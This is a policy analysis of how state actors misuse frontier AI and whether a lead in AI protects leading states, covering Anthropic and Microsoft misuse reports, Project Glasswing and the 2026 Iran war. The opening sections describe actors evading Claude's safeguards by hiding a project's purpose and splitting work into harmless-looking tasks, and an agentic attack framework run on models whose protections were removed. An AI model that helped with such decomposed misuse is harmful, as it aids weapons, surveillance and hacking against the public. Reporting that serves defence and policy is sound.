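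Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests. Others got through because the engineers hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so no single conversation revealed the whole project. They then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours they asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic found no evidence of an operational weapon and banned the accounts, but the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

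One failed test is weak evidence about the quality of the AI, because established rocket programmes have failures too. A successful test would not necessarily have created a new threat either. The Houthis had been firing missiles at Israel since 2023 with Iranian help, so a home-made missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres would mainly have made them less dependent on Iran.

### Iranian surveillance, malware and naval targeting

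Much of the Iranian activity that Anthropic found targeted Iranians. Two units associated with paramilitary and domestic security agencies together used 16 accounts. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. It used Claude to analyse more than 155,000 tweets and named 39 opposition accounts. The other, based in the city of Qom, built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected people's identities from social networks. Both units fed data into a central system, where each person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts and had a tab marked "action". Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but it often helped build the software that did so.

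A different Iranian actor profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and separately used Claude to make malware harder to recognise. Another developed malware and fake login pages to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of its openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the actor divided the job into small, harmless-looking tasks.

The naval case had the most direct connection to war. An actor linked to Iran used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting American ships in the region. The sources were all public: photo captions that named sailors, signals broadcast by ships and aircraft, commercial satellite imagery, and published lists of flaws in shipboard equipment. Claude saved the actor time, but a patient team of analysts could have produced the same handbooks. Anthropic does not link the handbooks to any attack.

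#### The biological cases

The headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also mentions "Iran-linked cases", but these were separate from the biological ones. Anthropic described five biological cases and withheld the countries involved, so its report does not tie any of them to Iran. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, nor did it regard the cases as evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack was imminent.

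Two of the cases show how much the quality of the model can matter. In one, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Safety filters blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher had to use two of the weakest, and Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. In the other case, someone who had bought access through a reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous.

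### Iran's use of AI in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) concludes that AI sped up Iran's hacking and propaganda but created no new kind of capability. Recorded Future sells intelligence about such threats, and it relies heavily on reports from other security and AI companies.

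In April a group that probably works for Iran's intelligence ministry used ChatGPT to refine a script for deleting databases, then used the script against an American vehicle-tracking service. The security company CloudSEK used an AI model to repeat an Iranian group's research. It found that in under five minutes an attacker could list American industrial devices that were exposed online and had known factory passwords. AI made the search much faster, but an attack would still depend on the owners never having changed those passwords. HarfangLab, another security company, studied a campaign against Iranian activists and concluded that AI had not made up for the attackers' lack of deep technical understanding.

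Recorded Future thinks AI helped Iran most in propaganda. The studio Explosive Media, which told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer, could produce a two-minute animated video mocking American leaders in about a day. Iranian diplomatic accounts, which also posted AI-generated material, attracted nearly a billion views in 50 days. In a separate campaign, 47 fake accounts drew more than 40 million views for invented scenes of American soldiers' distress and funerals. These view counts don't measure how many people believed the material.

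Iran's use of AI on the battlefield is unconfirmed. Before the war, its commanders advertised AI in missiles, drones and boats, but their wartime statements emphasised large salvos and the first combat use of a hypersonic missile. Between 28 February and 1 June, no published examination of a downed Iranian drone identified AI components, though Russia might have supplied some along with the other drone parts it provided. Iran did most of its damage with mass attacks on bases and civilian infrastructure and by disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, tactics it had planned since long before modern AI existed.

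A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in March 2025 that Iran had expanded its use of facial recognition to suppress dissent. Early in the war, a spokesman for the United Arab Emirates' defence ministry listed the types of Iranian drone the country had destroyed and mentioned no AI-enabled versions. Neither the mission nor the spokesman assessed whether AI gave Iran a new kind of capability. Iran's long internet blackout also hid a great deal from outside researchers.

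### North Korea's workers, thieves and weapons

North Korean hackers use AI mostly to deceive people. Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026) describes a Microsoft report of 29 October on eight North Korean groups. Three use AI throughout their work, four are rapidly increasing their use, and one uses it less. In June, one group posed as recruiters for three fake companies within five days. Another made more than 100 malicious PDF files for South Korean targets in August and September, dozens of them within minutes. Microsoft said people still directed the operations and still aimed for money, intelligence and sometimes sabotage.

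AI also helps North Koreans get remote jobs under false names. The National Law Review's *North Korean Threat Groups Using AI in Remote Technical Employee Schemes* (2026) reports a Microsoft warning from March that AI helped these workers get hired, stay hired and misuse their access. According to OKdiario's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte*, they use it to write CVs, pass programming tests, translate fluently and alter their faces and voices. Microsoft could not measure the effect of one group's suspected use of synthetic voice and video. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* describes an American case in which North Koreans got remote jobs at more than 100 companies, and one of them gained access to sensitive information at a defence contractor. LBC also describes a report by the security company TrendAI, which could not show that AI had helped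 to secure every job.

AI may help people with little skill the most. Marcus Hutchins, who investigates North Korean hackers for the security company Expel, told Wired that few of the technology workers North Korea sends abroad are highly skilled, and that AI lets the weaker ones run successful hacking campaigns. One group he studied wrote malware with ChatGPT and a programming assistant, then collected data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets by sending programmers fake job tests.

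| Theft | When | Amount | Known use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Not established |
| Programmers' wallets | January to March 2026 | Up to $12 million exposed | Writing malware |
| FaceStealer | 18 months to November 2026 | Over $400 million | Fake video |
| Binance | October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Not established |

The evidence that AI played a part is weakest for the largest thefts. The FBI blamed a North Korean group for the Binance theft, which The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency stolen* (2026) calls the biggest cryptocurrency heist on record. Kim lists the theft among the dangers of AI but does not say what AI contributed. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers, freezes $1.2bilion* reports that the thieves prepared for months and allegedly got in through a fake job interview that put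 malware on an employee's device. They then emptied the accounts in about 20 minutes.

In the FaceStealer scheme, hackers took over the account of someone the victim knew and arranged a video call. The victim saw a familiar face but heard nothing, and then installed malware disguised as a fix. The US Justice Department called the videos deepfakes, but TechRadar describes at least some of them as recordings stolen from earlier victims, which the hackers could play without using AI.

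The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) reports that governments and companies froze more than $2.7 billion of the Binance money. If North Korea keeps the remaining $3.6 billion, its gain will equal more than a tenth of its annual economic output, which South Korean estimates put at around $30 billion. North Korea's government denies any part in the theft, and Kim Yo Jong, its leader's sister, called the accusation a "grave political provocation" (quoted in Protos' *US seizes $1.2 billion frozen after North Korean Binance hack*).

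The public evidence on North Korea's AI weapons consists mostly of orders and demonstrations. Kim writes that Kim Jong Un has repeatedly ordered the development of AI-enabled drones since 2024, and that a party congress made them a priority in February 2026. In October North Korea demonstrated small AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles, and Kim Yo Jong boasted that its low-flying missiles could avoid interception. A government chooses the targets and conditions for its own demonstrations, so they do not show how the weapons would perform against South Korean jamming and air defences.

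### What no provider can see

The Washington Institute infers from the Claude cases that Iran may be using open-weight models in similar ways, where no company can monitor them. The inference is reasonable, but Anthropic's report is weak evidence for it, because the company could catch only people who chose to use Claude. More careful operators may have avoided Claude.

One sign of the hidden activity is ARTEX, an open-source program whose AI agents plan and carry out cyberattacks once a person sets a goal. A Chinese-language version appeared online in July 2026, and by November Microsoft had observed two North Korean groups and several Chinese ones using it. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) explains that ARTEX works with almost any language model, including open ones with their protections removed. No single provider can therefore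 see all its activity or stop it. The original developer withdrew the program in October, but copies still circulate.

Defenders can still detect automated attacks in their logs, though they may not be able to tell which model controlled them. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), a group aligned with the Chinese state went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, but it also caused more than 151,000 failed logins, which are hard to miss. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that later ones might be stealthier.

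A state can also use a rented model to build a system that runs on an open one. In Mali, which is not a rogue state in the sense used here, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned him. Iran could combine rented and open models in the same way, and the rented model's provider would see at most the design work.

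Investigators would need other evidence to fill these gaps. Computers seized from hackers could show which models they ran, and drone wreckage could show what was on board. It is hardest to establish what would have happened without AI. Microsoft can count lures and Anthropic can count messages, but to measure AI's effect fairly, investigators would need to compare similar operations with and without it, including the ones that failed. Like Anthropic, Microsoft has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells defences against hackers.

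### Is second-best AI already enough?

Kim argues that even limited AI can do disproportionate damage if a state builds it into weapons and hacking units it already has. Feike Hacquebord of TrendAI told LBC that attackers do not need to own the most advanced models because "what matters is access". The Yemeni cell and the fake workers support this view. The cell had rockets but needed programmers, and the workers' scheme paid well but had too few fluent, skilled people. In both cases, an available model helped make up for the shortage.

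Others could read the same record as evidence that leading states' advantage in AI still protects them. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report depended on a technique entirely new to defenders, and ARTEX also uses familiar methods. Perhaps rogue states have achieved only modest effects because they still lack access to the most dangerous models.

That would follow only if better models would have made the effects larger, and in many of these cases they probably would not have. A better model could not have given Iran more missiles, and the Binance thieves already had what they wanted. The bird flu case is better evidence for the protective view, because the researcher had to rely on weak models and got little expert help. The Iranian influence operators also provide some evidence for it. They used foreign phone numbers and disguised their location to reach Claude, although they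 could have downloaded an open model for free. They presumably found Claude better or easier to use, so keeping them off it should have made their work somewhat harder.

Both reports found modest effects, but almost all of their evidence dates from before rogue states could download a model as strong as GLM-5.3, the open model that came close to Mythos Preview at attacking browsers. GLM-5.3 was launched in mid-August. Recorded Future's evidence runs from January to June, and Anthropic's cases end in August.

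### Which harms depend on the quality of the AI

How much protection a lead gives depends on the kind of harm. The table below is a judgement about what most limits a rogue state in each case.

| Harm | What AI can add | What mainly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into well-maintained software | Finding unknown flaws and ways to exploit them | Quality of the model |
| Making a new biological weapon | Expert design and advice | Quality of the model, then a laboratory |
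| Building guided missiles | Software and fault-finding | Parts, fuel and repeated tests |
| Stealing cryptocurrency | Lures, false faces and malware | Patience and one careless employee |
| Repression at home | Software and analysis | Control of records, networks and police |
| Closing a shipping strait | Little that anyone has confirmed | Mines, boats and willingness to risk war |

A lead matters most in the first two rows of the table. A model that cannot find new flaws in a browser is of little use against a browser with no known flaws, so each month a rogue state goes without a better model protects the browser's users. Biology is similar until a scientist needs to grow and test something, when equipment and practical skill also matter.

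Building missiles depends more on money and materials than on AI. AI may save a small cell the cost of several engineers, which is a real gain for a poor movement, but the cell still has to buy parts and test rockets until one works. Export controls on those parts would continue to slow the cell even if it had the world's best model.

Willingness to risk retaliation matters most for theft and for closing a strait. Most governments could find hackers able to attempt a theft like the one from Binance, but they would fear the sanctions and reprisals that followed, while North Korea has much less to lose. Iran's threat to shipping depends on its coastline and on how much retaliation its leaders will accept, and a longer American lead in AI would change neither.

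## Whether a head start makes defence stronger

A better model protects a browser's users only if someone uses it to find and fix the browser's flaws before attackers have an equivalent model. The clearest test of this idea so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of putting it on general sale. The company was trying to use the time before attackers caught up, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

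### Who got the model first

Anthropic launched the scheme on 7 April with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Partners were to search their own systems for weaknesses and test those systems as an attacker would.

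The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement.

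In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved Project Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply to join.

OpenAI also restricted the hacking abilities of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, after classing those abilities as "critical", the highest level in its safety policy. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities, and OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The company planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak.

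Access restrictions are hard to enforce and can exclude the wrong people. Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor in the month it was announced. In June, Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* reported that the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, citing national security. Such a ban keeps out some hostile users, but also allied engineers who look after the same software.

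### What defenders found and fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the best-documented success. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws that month, including those found in other ways, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

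An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could buy, had led to only 22 fixes. But Mozilla had since built much better software for directing the models and checking their results, so the increase was not due to Mythos Preview alone. Firefox also has several layers of protection, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through them, so the 180 serious flaws were not each enough to take over a computer. Mozilla also saw the models repeatedly try one known escape route and fail, because its engineers had already closed it with a design change.

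Anthropic reported on 22 May that other partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

Results came much more slowly for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures below for reports and fixes come from a copy of the company's public dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later figures come from Anthropic's own page.

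| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known fixes released | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because most reports were recent and the industry's usual deadline was 90 days. That explanation no longer holds for those reports. Even if all 629 fixes were for the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Some of them may have been false alarms, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

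Outsiders have found problems with the figures. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's records almost five months into the project (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The dashboard listed 421 fixes, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in May that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, defenders had less of a head start than Anthropic claimed, because attackers could already use models nearly as good.

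Garrity's count dates from about when Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, so the head start over anyone with a suitable server was ending, at least for attacks on browsers. By then Anthropic had found about 26,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and even by its own figure, maintainers had released fixes for only 421.

### Where the time goes

AI has made it much faster to find security flaws, but several slower steps follow. A flaw remains dangerous until every owner of an exposed machine has dealt with it.

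1. Checking: Six outside security firms reproduce the flaws that Claude reports and judge how serious they are. By November they had reviewed about a sixth of the possible flaws.
2. Reporting: The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that had gone through this review. It sent another 3,225 without an independent check, which leaves maintainers to sort out the false alarms. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.
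3. Writing a fix: Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, so the real average will be longer once the slow cases are included.
4. Releasing it: Other companies build open-source code into their own products. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a program for encrypting connections, in which Mythos Preview found a way to forge a website's proof of identity. After wolfSSL's developers fix a flaw, a company that makes routers still has to test the new version and send out its own update.
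5. Installing it: Owners have to apply the update. A browser can do this overnight, but a hospital may have to take a scanner out of use, and a power company may have to wait for planned maintenance.

A company can fix flaws in its own code without most of the reporting and waiting. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security service used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, released fewer than a third as many known fixes in the year covered by the dashboard.

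If fixes are installed slowly, many computers can still be vulnerable when an attacker catches up. As a made-up example, suppose a million computers share a flaw, and half of those still vulnerable get the fix every 60 days. A six-month lead contains three such periods, so one-eighth of the computers, or 125,000, are still vulnerable when the attacker gets an equivalent model. If checking the flaw and writing the fix take the first 90 days, many more would be.

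| Lead | Still open if the fix is ready at once | Still open if the fix takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 125,000 | 354,000 |
| 12 months | 15,600 | 44,200 |
| 24 months | 240 | 690 |

When the fix is ready at once, halving the installation time protects as many computers as doubling the lead. If owners updated half of the remaining computers every 30 days, a six-month lead would leave 15,600 vulnerable, the same number as a 12-month lead at the slower rate. A longer lead does not protect computers that are never updated. If these make up 5 per cent of the total, 50,000 computers stay vulnerable until their owners replace or disconnect them.

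### A fix also helps attackers

An attacker can compare a program before and after an update. The changed lines show where the flaw was, which helps the attacker work out how to exploit it on machines that have not installed the update. North Korea's WannaCry worm spread between unpatched machines. AI makes the attacker's work cheaper, as Anthropic's $20 test of GLM-5.3-Flash showed.

Every fix a leading state's companies publish therefore gives a less capable attacker a clue about the flaw. Developers try to limit the damage by withholding details. Mozilla normally keeps its bug reports private for several months after a fix, and Anthropic's rule is to wait about 45 days. Withholding details helps less with open-source software, because anyone can read the changed code.

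Attackers seem to be getting faster. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws whose first known use by attackers came in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to first known use was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. In the illustration, about 400,000 of the million computers would still be open to attack after 80 days. Attackers had used 23 per cent of the flaws on or before the day of publication, when a published fix could have protected almost nobody. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now advises patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

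The same data are somewhat reassuring about flaws found by AI. Attackers had used only 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity counted, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for all flaws. They had used one of the 126 published flaws that he traced to Anthropic's project. That flaw, in the website software Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in. But these figures end in June, before GLM-5.3 came out, and evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw is published.

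### Attackers first, defenders later

The offence-defence balance compares how much attackers and defenders must invest to win. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model ground invasions and cyberattacks. In their models, when both sides invest more, the extra investment favours attackers while spending is low and defenders once it is high enough. They call this "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

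As a simplified example of this reasoning for software, suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
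|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides search very little, the attacker usually finds nothing. As both improve, the attacker becomes likely to find something the defender missed. Eventually the defender finds nearly everything, and the attacker's skill is of little use.

A lead lets the defender reach the high detection rates at the safe end of the table before the attacker does. If the defender finds 99 per cent of the flaws and the attacker only 50 per cent, the attacker's chance of getting in falls to about 5 per cent. But this assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If it repaired only one in eight, roughly the share of Anthropic's reports of flaws in open-source software that have a known fix, the attacker would get in more than 99 per cent of the time.

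Mozilla thinks Firefox is getting close to secure. *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have long had the advantage because they could have experts spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to find every flaw. Now that a model can do the same work cheaply, defenders can search everywhere. Mozilla writes that "the defects are finite" and that the model Mythos Preview found none that an elite human researcher could not have found.

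The argument would fail if developers added flaws as fast as they removed them. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports that Andrew Lohn (2025) also expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products to defend, though he thinks it may help developers design safer systems.

In *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 analysis for CNAS, Caleb Withers warned that new AI capabilities could shift the balance towards attackers unless defenders prepared for them. Glasswing's first months fit his warning for some defenders and Mozilla's optimism for others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. A hostile state can choose its victim, so a safer Firefox may not matter to North Korea if a regional hospital still runs ten-year-old software.

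### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", told business leaders that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. Their joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), says "The timeline is not years, it is months."

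CyberScoop took this to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be widely available within the year. The agencies themselves gave no date by which North Korea, Iran or anyone else would have such models, and they cited no evidence, secret or public, for their timeline. CyberScoop's reading was still about right for attacks on browsers, since Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 less than eight weeks later.

The agencies advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install updates faster, replace equipment that its makers no longer support, restrict who can reach important systems, and rehearse how they would respond to a breach. They admitted that none of this was new. They also told defenders to use AI to find flaws and spot intruders, but most of these measures would help an organisation without access to a frontier model.

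### Biology and drones

Biological defence takes longer than defending software because a vaccine can't be sent out like a software update. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. Eleven months was extraordinarily fast, and researchers could build on years of work on related viruses. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses, and health workers had to give them.

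AI might speed up vaccine design, but most of the delay comes afterwards. Designing a COVID-19 vaccine took days, while testing it took most of the year. Even with a better model, a health agency also cannot make a vaccine for every virus that an enemy might design, whereas Mozilla can search Firefox for flaws before anyone attacks. A lead is therefore useful mainly for the general preparations Toner lists, and one of them, developing vaccines against whole families of viruses, usually takes many years.

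Cost is the main obstacle to defending against drones. One of Iran's Shahed attack drones costs an estimated $20,000 to $50,000, while an interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million. At $35,000 each, 100 drones would cost $3.5 million, and shooting down each one with a single Patriot missile would cost $400 million. The attacker could win by making the defender run out of missiles, even if every missile hit its target.

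Better AI could help here by making cheap defences accurate. Ukraine has built small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars, and software that guided them to their targets without a skilled pilot would let an army use far more of them. The best model would be of little use to an army that had bought only Patriot missiles, because a leading state would still have to order the small interceptors, build them in large numbers and train crews. Meanwhile, the attacker could change its drones' speed, height or route.

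### How long a lead would have to be

The periods below are judgements about how long defenders would need to remove most of the danger.

| What needs protecting | Useful lead | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and large online services | About 3 months | Writing and checking the fixes |
| Open-source code inside other products | A year or more | Reaching every manufacturer and owner |
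| Old equipment in power grids and hospitals | Several years | Replacing machines that cannot take updates |
| People, against diseases in general | 2 years for stockpiles, longer for vaccines | Manufacturing and trials |
| People, against one newly designed virus | No fixed period is enough | Work on the vaccine starts after the virus appears |
| Cities and bases, against cheap drones | 2 to 3 years | Building interceptors and training crews |

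By the earlier estimate, a rogue state that relies on published models would have had an equivalent of Mythos Preview six to nine months after Anthropic announced it. Of the items in the table, only a browser could be protected in that time. Lengthening the lead to a year would mostly help open-source software, but paying maintainers to work through the reports they already have might achieve the same benefit for less money.

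Defenders also get a new head start with each stronger model, which may find flaws that the last one missed. A browser maker that can repair its code in weeks can use each head start, but a power company that takes five years to replace its equipment will still be fixing the flaws found by one model when attackers get the next.

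## Whether a lead lets leading states see into, disable or coerce hostile ones

A government whose power companies need years to replace old equipment might prefer to stop attacks at their source. Supporters of a lead expect advanced AI to help by uncovering a hostile state's secrets, disabling its armed forces and their weapons through hacking, and giving Washington leverage to make it comply with demands in negotiations.

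The main test so far is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The test is imperfect because the AI they used was much weaker than the systems Amodei and Aschenbrenner have in mind, and because their overwhelming air power makes AI's contribution hard to isolate.

### Knowing what a hostile state is doing

Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years before the war. The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), which relays a Financial Times investigation, reports that software used this and other data to build files on senior officials' bodyguards, covering their addresses, working hours, routes to work and the people they usually protected. Israel had also broken into payment systems and databases of the emergency headquarters Iran had prepared for its leaders, according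 to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026).

AI helped mainly by sorting this material. Israeli officials described a new, classified AI system that searches the stolen data for clues to leaders' locations and behavior. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer, told the newspaper that much of the data had always been available but that nobody could process it before.

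On 28 February Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Its intelligence services had followed his meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year. They learned that a meeting planned for that evening had moved to the morning, so the attackers moved up their opening strike. Hacked cameras and phones indicated that the officials were on their way, and a CIA informant confirmed it. Israel disrupted about a dozen phone towers to keep warnings from reaching Khamenei's guards, and its jets fired as many as 30 precision weapons. By the end of March, the Israeli military claimed to have killed more than 250 other senior officials.

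AI probably explains only part of the success. Sima Shine, a former official of Israel's spy agency Mossad, attributes it partly to a 2001 order that made Iran the agency's priority. A state that acquired a better model tomorrow would still need years to recruit informants and break into networks. Khamenei also made himself easy to reach by meeting his advisers above ground, although he had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have penetrated. A month later, Israeli officials still could not explain why he had done so.

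Such access can also lose much of its value once an attack begins. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, points out that Iran shut down its internet about four hours after the first strikes, and that bombing disrupts the daily routines the surveillance depended on. He concludes that dominance in hacking was very useful, but only for a few hours. He may be too pessimistic about intelligence gathering, since the killings of other leaders continued for weeks. His argument is stronger for operations that disrupt communications, because a government can switch off a network that its enemy controls.

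Weaker states can use some of the same methods. During the shorter war of June 2025, Iran hacked security cameras in Jerusalem to see what its missiles had hit.

Iran's uranium has proved harder to find than its leaders. Before the strikes of June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had accounted for 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In November 2026 the agency could not verify its location or condition, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The US State Department was offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that American intelligence also had important gaps. AI can track bodyguards by analysing phone calls and parking habits, but containers of uranium in a tunnel leave far fewer clues.

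### Disabling weapons in secret

The best-known attempt to disable a hostile state's weapons programme by hacking is the Stuxnet worm, which analysts generally attribute to the United States and Israel. Albright, Brannan and Walrond reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant in late 2009 or early 2010. They thought Stuxnet could have been the cause, although centrifuges of this type often broke anyway. The plant had about 9,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011).

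Enrichment recovered within the year. The plant stopped for up to a week in November 2010, perhaps because of Stuxnet, but the Institute for Science and International Security (2010) found that its average monthly output had risen. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) reports that by October 2011 the plant was making about 150 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month. It needed 5,860 centrifuges, disproportionately more than the year before, so it had become less efficient. In a February 2011 report that Iran Times quotes, the institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

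The loss may have hurt Iran more than is apparent from the output figures. The institute estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. Iran had installed 9,000, lost about 1,000 others in normal use and lost another 1,000 to Stuxnet, so by that estimate it could have built only 1,000 to 4,000 more.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) concludes that hacking can slightly increase the power a strong state already has over a weak one, challenging the view that it mainly helps the weak against the strong. Stuxnet was complex to build, and he argues that this complexity makes attacks harder and defence more feasible than most people assume.

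AI might make that addition larger, because models like Mythos Preview find software flaws quickly. But an attacker would still need to learn how the equipment in a closed plant behaves, and the plant's engineers could replace what broke.

North Korea's missile programme is a less certain case. The New York Times reported in March 2017 that three years earlier President Obama had ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the programme. In 2016 North Korea tested its Musudan medium-range missile eight times, and seven of the tests failed. Sabotage may have caused some of the failures, but nobody has shown this publicly. New missiles often fail, and North Korea launched these only weeks or months apart, which left its engineers little time to correct faults.

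North Korea then switched engines and succeeded. It flew a new intermediate-range missile in May 2017 and its first two intercontinental missiles that July. In November it tested a larger one that could, in theory, reach any part of the mainland United States. If the sabotage worked at all, it delayed North Korea by no more than a few years, after which the country had a much more dangerous missile than the Musudan.

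### Thirteen thousand targets

In 2026 the United States used bombs to disable Iran's weapons and AI to help choose the targets. American commanders used the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir that combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications on one screen. It suggests targets, weapons and the units best placed to attack. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Palantir added Anthropic's model Claude in late 2024, and that the combined system can rank targets by importance and draw up new lists within minutes of a damage report.

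Accounts of Claude's role differ. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, says Claude turned intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* notes that Claude's precise function is classified. Maven also uses older image-recognition programs, so evidence that Maven was useful does not show how much a frontier language model contributed. The Pentagon was still using Claude when the war began, despite the dispute that led it to ban Anthropic.

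US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the strikes on Iran and more than 13,000 by 9 April. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites Craig Jones, who studies military targeting at Newcastle University, as saying that strikes of that speed and volume would have been impossible, or almost impossible, without AI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the pace new for the United States.

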